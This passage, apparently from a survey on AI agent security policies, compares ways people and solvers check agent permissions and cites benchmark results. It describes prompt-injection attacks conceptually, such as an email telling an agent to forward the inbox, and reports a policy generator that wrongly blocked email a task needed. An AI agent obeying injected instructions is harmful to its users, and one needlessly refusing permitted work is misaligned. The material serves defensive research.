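Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools that a model generated for each task. Tests that count successful attacks, such as Progent's, can make a weak policy look good when the agent's model is hard to fool.

Tiffany and colleagues used an analytical method instead. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. A policy blocks an attack only if no permitted sequence of calls achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every check by a language model passes, and that any deferred part of the policy permits everything if it was written from text the attacker could influence. They treated the policy generator as reliable when the attacker could not influence its input.

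To decide each case, they first checked whether the policy completely forbids a tool that the attack needs. Where the benchmark included a ready-made attack, they tested whether the policy would permit it, and they also had another agent search for a way to get the attack past the policy. They decided the remaining cases by hand.

The method covered two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, and pairing each with the attacker goals for the same environment produced 949 attack instances. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. It came with no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote 212 that target tools and data the task already uses. One goal was to describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback.

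| Test | Attack instances | Tool list blocked | Sapien blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

How much security a simple list gives up therefore depends heavily on the task. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the task doesn't, so a list that omits the tool stops them. Ana's mail summary is such a task, and she could check its one-line list in a few seconds. On Toolathlon, the attacks misuse tools that the task requires, and the list left more than two-thirds of them possible. The refund and the Acme invoice are harder cases like these, because the agent has to be able to pay someone.

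These percentages measure what a policy leaves possible for an attacker with full control, not the chance that an agent will be hijacked. Tiffany and colleagues describe their tool list as Conseca-style, but Conseca's policies put conditions on arguments and the list doesn't. The study also didn't test patterns or Cedar rules, which fall between the two formats it compared, so it can't show how much a few readable limits, such as a fixed vendor and a maximum amount, would have narrowed the gap. Sapien's generator also criticized and revised its own draft, while the tool list came from a single attempt, so some of Sapien's advantage may come from the extra revision.

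A generator can write a loose policy even in a language that could express a tighter one. On Toolathlon, this accounted for 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block. Often the policy specified a file's folder but not its name. In AgentDojo, such errors accounted for only 1.8% of the failures, but one of them would worry Ana. The policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient. In another case, the generator got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter without any limit. The condition looked sensible, so a reader could easily assume it worked.

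On both benchmarks, over 80% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. For instance, the attacker might change the content of a message the agent is supposed to write, which no fixed rule about recipients or amounts can prevent. Even a perfectly attentive reader of the policy couldn't prevent such attacks by correcting a line of code.

On AgentDojo, the simple list reduced the number of completed tasks by zero to two out of 97, while Sapien reduced it by one to five. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, Sapien did better than the list. A list has to permit a tool completely or not at all, and the generator often left out risky tools. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to work through a to-do list that had arrived by email. The list's generator did not permit `send_email`; the stated reason was the risk of leaking data. The task failed because one item required a reply. Sapien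 deferred the decision and then permitted an email to the sender only.

Sapien's failures often came from details that weren't available to the generator. One policy required the hotel's name to be "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Ana would readily approve that condition because it repeats her own words.

The complicated policies also take longer to generate. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, each took 148 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. Tiffany and colleagues intend the system to work without people auditing its policies, and their evaluation didn't include human readers.

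### What happened when people read permissions and file rules

Our evidence about actual readers comes from experiments with phones and office computers. The experiments below are much older than today's agents, and their participants read permission lists and file rules, not patterns, Cedar or anything like Sapien.

The format most similar to a tool list is an Android permission list. In 2011, when someone installed an app, an Android phone showed a screen listing the permissions the app wanted, each a short phrase under a larger heading. Felt, Ha and colleagues asked 302 Android users what such permissions allow an app to do (*Android Permissions*, 2012). Each person answered three multiple-choice questions drawn from a set of eleven. On average, people got 21% right, and only eight people (2.6%) got all three right.

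An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. Although 53% of the answers contained at least one correct choice, someone approving a policy has to meet the stricter standard, because they need to know everything a permission allows.

Felt and colleagues thought people might do better with an app they knew, so they had 25 users in a laboratory read out the permissions of an app on their own phone and explain each one. The average participant explained 39% correctly, and the best 83%. Six explained 70% or more, so some people could understand most of a list. The researchers also asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, which is close to what a policy reader has to work out. By their count, 36% answered correctly, 56% answered incorrectly, and the rest were unsure. Most of those who were wrong believed the app could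 send messages when it couldn't.

Many of these mistakes came from the headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% of people thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35.3% knew it let the app make calls. In the laboratory, 29% of the explanations were too broad, nearly all because of a heading. One participant saw "Personal Information" above a permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

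A tool list for an agent might be easier to understand than Android's permissions. A word like `pay` is plainer than "Read phone state and identity", and Ana has just typed the request that the list is for. But Android used the same vocabulary for every app, so people had a chance to learn it, whereas many developers name an agent's tools, and the list may change with every task. The Android results are a good reason not to assume that short phrases are self-explanatory, though we can't use them to predict Ana's score.

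Rules are even harder to read when they interact. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a project page from Purdue University's security research center, gives an example from Windows XP file permissions. A user named wesley can change a file because he belongs to a group with that permission. The group's rules are on a different screen, so he appears to have permission to read the file but not to change it. CERIAS reports that many people in user studies misread this policy.

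An Expandable Grid shows the combined effect of the rules instead of the rules themselves. It lists users along one side and files along the other, and colored squares show whether each user can read, change, run or delete each file. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, tested the display with 36 participants and found that it "vastly outperformed" the Windows interface on a broad range of tasks.

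The researchers had changed both the display and how the computer settles conflicts between rules, so they ran a second study to separate the two effects. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) describes the study, in which 54 novices trained for ten minutes and then worked on twelve tasks. One group used the grid with a method that favors the more specific rule, another used the grid with the Windows method, and a third used the ordinary Windows interface. In one task, a student named Charles has graduated but will keep singing in the choir. The participant has to add him to the alumni group and make sure he can still read the choir's lyrics. If the alumni group is barred from the lyrics folder, a rule that allows Charles personally will help when specific rules win, but it may do nothing when denials win.

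The method for settling conflicts between rules affected how well people did, whichever interface they used. Favoring the more specific rule helped people resolve conflicts, although it wasn't better in every task. For agent policies, this suggests that a cleaner interface can't make up for confusing rules. Cedar's principle that a `forbid` always wins may be easy to state, but the second study gives some reason to test whether people predict its effects correctly.

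A grid would suit a tool list, and it could show the combined effect of several Cedar rules on a few chosen calls. It works less well for whole policies because `pay` accepts endlessly many vendors and amounts, whereas Windows has a finite number of users and files to list along the sides. A Sapien policy can also treat the same call differently depending on what came before.

### Spend, send, delete and read private data

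Another approach is to write rules about consequences without naming tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and the choice applies across all tools. These rules are shorter than any of the formal policies above and need no technical knowledge.

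They are also too coarse for Ana to express "pay Acme". For spending, "allow" and "never" leave her with the same dilemma as a fixed policy. "Ask" postpones the decision until the agent proposes a payment.

The enforcer also needs a record of which tools spend money and which send or delete data. In Yan's prototype, a language model labels each tool when the agent first discovers it, using the tool's name, description and list of accepted arguments. The labels cover the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own files and accounts. A tool may have several labels. The system stores them and applies the strictest matching rule whenever the agent calls the tool. It doesn't check each call's arguments, so a tool that can do many things has the same labels whether a particular use is harmless or dangerous.

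To test this mapper, Yan collected 538 tools and selected 120 for three people to label independently, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions and tested the mapper on the other 100. The mapper chose the same main action as the human labelers for 90.0% of the tools, but it matched their full set of action labels for only 69.0%. A tool that mainly updates records may also delete them, and a "never delete" rule depends on that second label. The mapper agreed with the labelers 77.8% of the time on data sensitivity, which a rule about private information relies on.

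Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action on the 120 tools. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. When the system sent the mapper's less confident decisions to the user, the share wrongly allowed to run without review fell from 14% to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the mapper was confident about most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the threshold for asking the user.

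The mapper's answers also varied. Yan picked ten clear tools and ten difficult ones and had it label each tool ten times. The clear tools always got the same labels, but the action labels for five of the difficult ones changed between runs. Since the system normally stores the first answer, Ana and a colleague could both choose "never delete" and end up with different protection for the same tool.

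These error rates come from a hard selection of tools, so an ordinary collection might produce fewer mistakes. But tool names and descriptions come from whoever supplies the tool, and Yan didn't test misleading ones or descriptions with hidden instructions for the mapper. Yan concludes that the mapper isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. In an experiment with 113 people, Yan replaced it with fixed labels that a researcher had checked.

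Ana could understand "never delete anything" without knowing that one of her tools lacks the label. An interface could show her which tools each rule covers, but she would then be reading a list of tools again, possibly hundreds, and judging from names and descriptions whether each can delete something, which is the question the mapper got wrong.

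## Can a plain-language summary stand in for the policy?

The plain sentence was the easiest version of Ana's invoice policy to read, so an obvious design is to enforce a formal policy and show her a sentence that describes it. Her check is then only as reliable as the match between the sentence and the policy, which depends on how the sentence was produced.

### Three ways to write the sentence

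The easiest way to get a plain-language summary is to ask a model to explain the policy. For the Cedar rule that permits `pay` when the vendor is "Acme" and the amount is at most 500, the model might write "The agent can pay your Acme invoice." This reads well but omits that the agent can pay $500 whatever the invoice shows, and can do so repeatedly. Conseca's rationales are also free-form explanations, and the generator that writes them also receives the user's request. It can easily describe what the user asked for instead of what the rule does, which may be why Alice's rationale mentioned a list of recipients that the pattern did not check.

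Fixed templates avoid this. Ordinary code puts each part of the rule into a prepared sentence, such as "Allow `pay` if the vendor is exactly 'Acme' and the amount is 500 or less", so it can't leave out a condition. For Alice's recipient pattern, a correct template would produce "the recipient contains '@work.com' anywhere", and the word "anywhere" might make her suspicious. But if the person who wrote the template misunderstood `re.search`, every summary that uses the template will contain the same mistake.

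Templates usually describe rules one at a time, so even accurate sentences about the business-hours payment policy would leave the reader to work out how its rules combine. Templates also reuse the rules' own terms. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a language for logical rules, to enforce agent policies. One of its rules blocks an action if it sends information to an outsider, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive information. This description is accurate, but to tell which emails the rule would block, a reader needs to know four more rules that trace dependence through earlier steps, and which inputs the system treats as untrusted.

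In the third method, the model fills in a form with a limited set of fields instead of writing the policy, and code turns the completed form into both the policy and its description. The idea is older than language models. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) lists PERMIS, a restricted language for access rules in shared computing systems. In *Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language*, Schwitter (2018) built a grammar that translates restricted English into a logic program and back. Unless someone edits the program in between, the resulting text always has the same meaning as the original. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which constructs policies for testing agents, similarly uses templates. They cover ten families of policy, and each includes code that checks a proposed call, for example by comparing an amount with a limit.

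A form can record only what it has fields for. The form in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) has fields for who may do what, to which resource and under which condition. It can't express quantities, so Ana's $500 limit wouldn't fit.

The policy and description can also disagree even though they come from the same form. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into the Policy Machine, an enforcement program from the US standards institute NIST. The program can't check conditions such as "after registration closes", so the first version they exported granted every conditional permission at all times. This made 98 of 715 permissions broader than in the written policy, while a sentence generated from the form would still have included the condition. They recommend a stricter export that omits conditional permissions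 and leaves the application to check them.

### A round trip through English

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, measured how well free-form explanations preserve a policy's meaning. They gave a model an AWS policy and asked for an explanation detailed enough for someone else to write an equivalent one. A fresh session of the same model then wrote a policy from the explanation alone. A solver compared the two policies, which counted as equivalent only if they allowed exactly the same requests. The researchers used almost 600 policies, made up of 41 from AWS user forums and altered copies of them.

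| Models | Rebuilt policies equivalent to the original |
|---|---|
| Grok 3, the best of the reasoning models | 93.7% |
| Other reasoning models except Claude | 86.4% or more |
| Claude | 36.0% |
| Models without a reasoning step | 15.4–45.8% |

Vatsa and colleagues describe two general faults in model-written policies, both of which make the policy broader, but they don't break the failures down by type of policy. One fault is drift, as when "read access to project files" becomes access to everything matching `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The other is generalizing from examples, as when a mention of storage for logs and backups becomes access to any storage with "log" or "backup" in its name.

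A failed round trip doesn't show whether the explanation left something out or the second session misread it. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although GPT-6 Astra's trouble with Cedar suggests that translating English into a policy is still difficult.

A successful round trip doesn't show that Ana could use the explanation. The researchers asked for completeness, so a good explanation might be as long and technical as the policy. The model was also reading its own prose. If it writes "files for the project" to describe a rule that covers every file whose name starts with "project", the fresh session may well recover that rule from the phrase, but Ana might not.

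As a further test, the model explained the rebuilt policy, and software scored how similar this explanation was to the first one. The reasoning models' scores ranged only from 90.7% to 96.0%, and Claude's was in that range even though nearly two-thirds of its rebuilt policies were not equivalent to the originals. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers that reflects its general meaning, then compares the lists. By that measure, "Developers may read files in project-data" and "Developers may read files in folders starting with project-" are nearly the same, but the second also lets developers read files in a folder called project-payroll. A single word, such as "only" or "or", can change a permission while hardly changing the text's general meaning. A person who skims two summaries could easily make the same mistake.

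Vatsa and colleagues also showed each model a policy with 20 requests, ten allowed and ten denied, and asked whether the policy allowed each one. The reasoning models got between 59.1% and 67.9% right, where guessing would get 50%. If an interface lets Ana ask follow-up questions about her policy, a model may explain the policy well overall and still give the wrong answer when she asks whether the agent could pay a particular vendor.

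### A readable policy that no person read

Organizations often don't have an up-to-date written policy to summarize. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) starts from records of who accessed what. A conventional algorithm derives formal rules from the records, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the rules into a report that managers are supposed to verify and correct.

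The prompt includes instructions to use an authoritative tone and describe business logic instead of technical specifications. Its examples of suitable wording include "organizational policies" for technical rules. Managers may prefer a summary written this way, but someone checking permissions needs the specifications.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded how accurately and fully the text captured each rule. Average scores ranged from 90.0% for a set of three rules to 99.8% for a set of 22. In the set of three, Gemini had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. Two of the three rules got full marks, so the third must have scored about 70%.

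It is hard to judge the possible harm from that score. Suppose one rule lets nurses read records on their own ward and another lets senior nurses read and edit records throughout the hospital. The summary "Nurses may read and edit patient records" merges the two rules and is badly wrong about most nurses. A manager who saw only this summary might try to correct a permission that doesn't exist. If the summary instead left out the senior nurses' wider access, the manager might approve that access without knowing about it.

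No people took part in this evaluation, so "human comprehensible" in the title describes a goal that the evaluation did not test. The grades also measure only how well the text covers the rules. Claude checked each rule separately against the text, so a sentence describing a permission that no rule grants might not have lowered any score.

### Translating each rule back

Habib and colleagues use a model's judgment more narrowly. After their compiler builds the policy, a fixed template turns each rule into one English sentence. A model is given this sentence, the sentence the rule came from in the original document, and the two sentences before that one. It judges whether the original contains the same rule for the same resource. Five simple checks that don't use a model look for signs of misreading, such as a "may" or "must" in the original when the form records no permission or duty. A person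 reviews whatever the model or the checks flag.

They tried this on 714 policy sentences from public requirements documents for health records, course registration and a conference system. The researchers marked the results themselves, with a model's help, and judged the extracted rules faithful to 95.7% of the sentences and wrong for the other 31. The method sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 errors. Of the rest, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

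| Error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or duty recorded only as one thing belonging to another | 18 | 17 |
| Duty with the wrong trigger | 7 | 7 |
| Missing condition | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| Empty original sentence | 1 | 1 |

The row for missing conditions is the most troubling, though it covers only four cases. A permission without its condition is too broad, and human readers are also likely to miss the omission. The judge's question may partly explain its misses, because a document that lets students register until Friday does contain something very like an extracted rule that lets them register.

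In a separate test the researchers inserted 650 errors into existing policies, and the judge found 94.6% of them. It caught every case where a permission had become a prohibition or the reverse. It also caught 90.8% of rules that named too broad a resource, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. Earlier checks of the policy's structure had found 9.2% of those, because a rule about the wrong resource is still well formed. The 94.6% doesn't cover missing conditions, the kind of error the method handled worst in practice, because the researchers inserted none.

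For someone like Ana, the most useful result is probably that 10.5% of sentences were sent to review. A person can check a few flagged rules against their sources much more carefully than a whole policy. The drawback is that nobody rechecks the rest, which here contained five errors.

### Can a second model vouch for the first?

If two models made unrelated mistakes, the second would catch most of the first's errors. Mondl and Maisel rely partly on this idea when they have a critic model review the Cedar policies that a generator model writes, but they also check the output with a formal schema.

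In the main test, Habib and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, both to fill in the forms and to judge the results. They then repeated the judging with gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family. It found 24 of the 31 errors, compared with Qwen's 26, and caught only one of the five that Qwen had missed. The models may share a blind spot, or the four errors they both missed may simply be hard to see. Checks that didn't use a model caught many of the errors. One of them flagged 11 sentences, and 10 were errors.

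The argument has a bigger problem, which better judges wouldn't solve. Alice's rationale accurately described the rule about "urgent" subject lines. Any number of models could correctly confirm that the two matched, and she would still have a policy she never wanted. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the policy represents what the user intended, and that it doesn't cover unsafe actions the policy permits.

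A judge could instead compare the policy with the user's request, as Habib and colleagues compare rules with a requirements document. But Ana's request, unlike a requirements document, contains no spending limit, so a strict judge would object to any limit the generator chose, even a sensible one. A lenient judge would have to accept additions that seem reasonable, as the generator's mistakes often do.

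### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Only a person can decide whether the policy is what she wanted, so it matters whether a faithful description helps her notice when it isn't. The closest evidence comes from PolicySummarizer, a tool that Vatsa and colleagues built. A program derives an exact pattern for the files a policy allows. A model then writes a simpler pattern, and the program measures how much the two overlap. If the overlap is too small, the user sees the exact pattern instead.

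Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool on 41 software engineers and graduate students. In one task, a policy had several strict-looking statements and one broad statement that allowed access to all the storage. Of the 41 people, 25 correctly listed what the policy allowed when they read the raw text, and all 41 did with the tool. In another task, two policies looked different but allowed the same things. Eighteen people recognized from the raw text that the second policy added no access, compared with 39 using the tool.

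Everyone did the tasks with the raw policy first and then repeated them with the tool, so practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not most of it. These results do concern whole policies, but neither policy was for an agent's task, and the readers had moderate experience with AWS and were reading file patterns, not prose. The overlap score can also miss a small but important difference, such as one confidential file among thousands of harmless ones. Vatsa and colleagues advise requiring exact agreement when the stakes are high.

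Most other experiments concern AI advice on single decisions, such as whether a review is fake or a defendant will reoffend. People in these experiments often accept wrong answers just as readily when the AI explains them. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this depends on how much effort it takes to check the explanation compared with doing the task. In earlier experiments, the two took about the same effort, so people had little reason to check. They report that explanations can reduce overreliance when checking is easier. One of their tasks was solving a maze, where finding a way through takes a while but seeing whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick.

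Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, accept the maze result but think it is unusual. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Of the 29 results they list from earlier studies, five involved explanations that made verification possible, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits their view, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

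Fok and Weld also call the faithfulness of explanations "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide, but they mean faithfulness to the model's reasoning. A policy summary's faithfulness to the policy matters a great deal, because Ana has nothing else to check. Their argument does give a reason to doubt rationales, which present the generator's reason for a rule. Some of the studies they review found that an explanation increased people's trust whatever its quality. Ana can compare "The agent can pay Acme up to $500, any number of times" with what she wanted, while "The amount has a limit for your safety" may reassure her without giving her anything to verify.

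Even a good explanation may help Ana reject a bad policy without helping her confirm a good one. Fok and Weld note that an invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that there is no valid one. If a policy permits one call that Ana would refuse, such as a second payment to Acme, she can tell in seconds that it is too broad. But a list of permitted calls that she would accept, however long, can't show that the policy is tight enough. It may therefore be most useful to show her a bad call that the policy allows, if there is one, but something has to find it first.

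## What part of the checking can software do?

A solver can find a bad call that a policy allows, or prove that there isn't one, if someone has defined "bad" precisely enough. The easiest way to define it is by comparison with an earlier policy. If Ana was happy with yesterday's rule and a generator has since changed it, she mainly needs to know which calls the new rule allows that the old one didn't.

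### Comparing two versions of a payment rule

Let old(x) mean that the old policy allows the tool call x, and new(x) that the new policy allows it. The solver looks for a call that makes this statement true:

new(x) AND NOT old(x)

If there is no such call, the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows, so the change has narrowed the agent's permissions or left them as they were. If there is one, the solver returns it as a counterexample, with a value for every argument.

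Suppose the old rule lets the agent pay Acme up to $500, and the generator proposes a lower limit but a longer list of vendors:

```
old:  vendor is "Acme"               AND  amount <= 500
new:  vendor is "Acme" or "Birch"    AND  amount <= 200
```

The old rule refuses a payment only if the vendor isn't Acme or the amount is above $500. The new rule allows nothing above $200, so any payment it allows that the old rule refuses must go to a vendor other than Acme. The only other vendor the new rule accepts is Birch. The solver might return `pay("Birch", 200)`, and an interface could ask Ana whether the agent may pay Birch $200, which she can answer without reading either rule.

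Running the same search in the other direction, old(x) AND NOT new(x), finds what the agent has lost.

| New rule | New permissions | Lost permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Acme, up to $300 | None | $301–500 to Acme |
| Acme, up to $800 | $501–800 to Acme | None |
| Acme or Birch, up to $500 | Up to $500 to Birch | None |
| Acme or Birch, up to $200 | Up to $200 to Birch | $201–500 to Acme |

These systems use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logical search with built-in rules for numbers, text and other kinds of data. An SMT solver reasons about a policy's conditions instead of trying calls one by one, so it can check the policy even if it allows infinitely many calls. It also works out how rules combine. Given the faulty Cedar payment policy and a formal version of its requirement, a solver could return the case where the manager, at the office, pays an unapproved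 invoice at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

The choice of counterexample matters, though. If the generator raises Ana's limit from $500 to $50,000, a payment of $501 is a valid counterexample, and she might well approve it. An interface should probably have the solver find the largest newly allowed payment, or one to a vendor she has never paid. Even then, if she accepts the example, she has judged only one of the newly allowed calls.

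### Asking only when permissions grow

Progent, which Yu and colleagues reran on banking tasks, uses this comparison while the agent is working. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model that manages the policy proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. The solver finds that the new policy would allow calls that the old one would have refused, so it classifies the update as an expansion, which needs approval.

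Next, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. The agent then reads the recent mail, which includes a prompt injection with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the injection leads the model to propose allowing `send_email`, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The formal test also counts a mixed change, such as the one that adds Birch and lowers the limit, as an expansion.

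An attacker who fools the model still can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. But this guarantee is relative to the first policy, which nobody checks in Shi and colleagues' automatic settings. If that policy lets the agent pay anyone, a later rule that lets it pay anyone up to $10,000 narrows its permissions, so Progent will apply the rule without asking for approval.

The software that compares policies also has to interpret rules the same way as the software that enforces them. Progent uses a solver called Z3 to compare policies, but enforces them with a separate library for JSON Schema, a format for describing data. In JSON Schema, as with `re.search`, a pattern can match anywhere in the text unless it is anchored. If the version given to Z3 had to match the whole text, Z3 would treat a rule like Alice's recipient pattern as narrower than the rule actually enforced.

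Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% without a defense to 1.0%. This result is little evidence of how much the solver contributed, because they set the system to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone, with updates switched off, reduced attack success to 2.5%, so it provided most of the protection. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, but an agent could then never get past the first step of Alice's to-do list.

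With human review of the first policy and every expansion, attack success was 0%. Shi and colleagues assumed an idealized reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never leave the recipient of `send_money` unrestricted and would always reject a malicious address. The 0% therefore depends on correct answers, and the test didn't measure how often real people would give them.

A second benchmark, ASB, gives some reason for doubt. The attack success rate there fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic approval. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues think even people would struggle to tell the tools apart. A concrete example won't help Ana much if it names a malicious tool that sounds like the one she uses.

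More encouragingly, only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. If the same held for Ana's tasks, software could handle most changes to her policies without involving her. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent that learns much of what it has to do as it goes would presumably need more expansions.

### Checking a policy against a stated requirement

Ana's first policy has no earlier version, but the solver can compare it with a requirement instead:

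policy(x) AND NOT requirement(x)

If her requirement is that the agent may only pay vendors she has paid before, any result is a payment to someone new.

Amazon has used this approach on cloud policies for years. An AWS policy is a list of statements in which, as in Cedar, one denial overrides any number of permissions, according to *CloudFix* (2025). A reader has to keep the whole list in mind, while a solver can treat it as one formula. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) describes Zelkova, an internal AWS service that uses automated reasoning to check that policies meet security requirements and don't grant unintended access. Zelkova can also check whether one policy permits everything another does, according to *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026). Rungta's invited conference paper, listed in the references of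 *CloudSec* (2023), is titled "A billion SMT queries a day", which gives some idea of the scale.

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020), also by Amazon researchers, describes a way to summarize a policy as a few short findings. For Ana, a finding might be "The agent can pay Acme up to $500" or "The agent can read every invoice". Each finding is simple enough to write as a formula, so a solver can check a list of them against the policy. The list is incomplete if the policy permits a call that no finding covers, and it overstates the policy if a finding covers a call that the policy blocks. If there are no such calls, the summary matches the policy, which was impossible to guarantee for a model's free-form explanation. However, an exact list may be long, and a shorter one has to be vaguer.

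Cedar comes with tools for similar analysis, and *AutoCedar* (2026) combines two of them with a language model. Before the model writes any policy, the system derives a formal target from reviewed material and links each part of the target to its source sentences. Once the model has written a policy, Cedar's validator looks for rules that don't fit the application's definitions. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which turns policies into formulas, helps find calls on which the policy misses the target. The model receives these failures, with any counterexamples, and tries again. The target stays the same, so the model can't make the policy pass by weakening the requirement.

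Given a formal target, AutoCedar produced a policy that met it in all 221 benchmark tasks. In a separate test with 200 cases, it had to work out the intention itself, and its policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89.0% of them. The same model without the loop reached 66.0%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that meeting a formal target is now easier than choosing one, and that most of the remaining errors come from that choice. Both tests covered business rules, not policies for an agent's task.

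#### ActGov

ActGov builds rules for agents and uses a rule set only after it passes every safety query. A query might test whether the rules could ever allow the agent to send data outside when untrusted content has led it to do so. If there is a counterexample, the rules go back for revision.

To make such questions manageable, ActGov describes each situation with a fixed set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. The records include whether an action sends data outside and where its arguments came from. Ordinary code fills in many of these values, but a language model has to fill in those that require understanding text. If the model records that Ana provided an account number when it really came from a stranger's email, the software will correctly apply the rules to a false description.

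The researchers built the rules from half the attack cases in each of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the less predictable AgentDyn, and tested them on the other half. GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. With four different agent models, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn. Without a defense, between 3.1% and 11.1% of attacks succeeded.

*ActGov* also reports what happened when the researchers used rules built for one benchmark on the other. These are the figures for one agent model, DeepSeek-v4-pro:

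| Tasks | Rules built on | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No rules | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | No rules | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The transferred rules had passed all their safety queries, but they let the agent do hardly anything. A policy that forbids everything passes any query that only checks for harmful calls, so to catch over-restriction, someone also has to state which calls the policy must allow. The 0.7% shows the opposite problem, since some attacks got through rules that had passed every query. Either the queries didn't cover those attacks or the records described the situation wrongly.

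It isn't clear how much the human review contributed. In a separate test on AgentDyn, the researchers removed the review, halved the training data and stopped after five rounds. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 28.3% to 53.3% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules. Having less data or fewer rounds could explain much of that drop.

#### VeriGuard

VeriGuard mostly checks the policy code before the agent runs. It first looks for ambiguities in the user's request and asks about them, or picks the most plausible reading if there is no one to ask. It then runs automatically generated tests on the code. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that whenever certain conditions hold before the code runs, certain others hold afterwards.

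If Ana says "never refund more than $50", the condition might be that the code approves a refund only if the amount is at most 50. A proof that the code meets this condition would cover every possible amount, which no set of tests could do. But if she meant $50 per customer in total, the proof would still be valid, and the agent could send Ben $50 ten times. *VeriGuard* acknowledges that the soundness of its verification depends on the user manually validating the generated conditions. This is less work than reading the program, but Ana would still need to read formal conditions and notice that none of them limited each customer's total.

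On ASB, VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested. Giving a language model the same information and asking it whether each action complied also reduced attack success to zero, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under attack with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the other approach. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof, so this benchmark couldn't show whether the proof prevented any further attacks.

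The other two tests had rules about which users may do what. VeriGuard decided every question about hospital databases correctly. On web tasks it was right 95.1% to 97.2% of the time, and most of its mistakes blocked permitted actions. In all these tests, a language model read the agent's proposed action and extracted the values that the policy code needed. If the model misreads a $500 refund as $50, the proven code will approve it as a $50 refund.

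### When nobody has written the requirements down

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with software projects that have no reliable policy to compare a new one with. The system searches a project's code, comments and documentation for evidence about who should have access. One model writes a policy from this evidence and fixes the errors that the policy language's validator reports, such as invalid expressions or references to missing attributes. A model from a different company reads the same evidence and writes test requests, each with the expected decision. The system then runs these tests on the policy.

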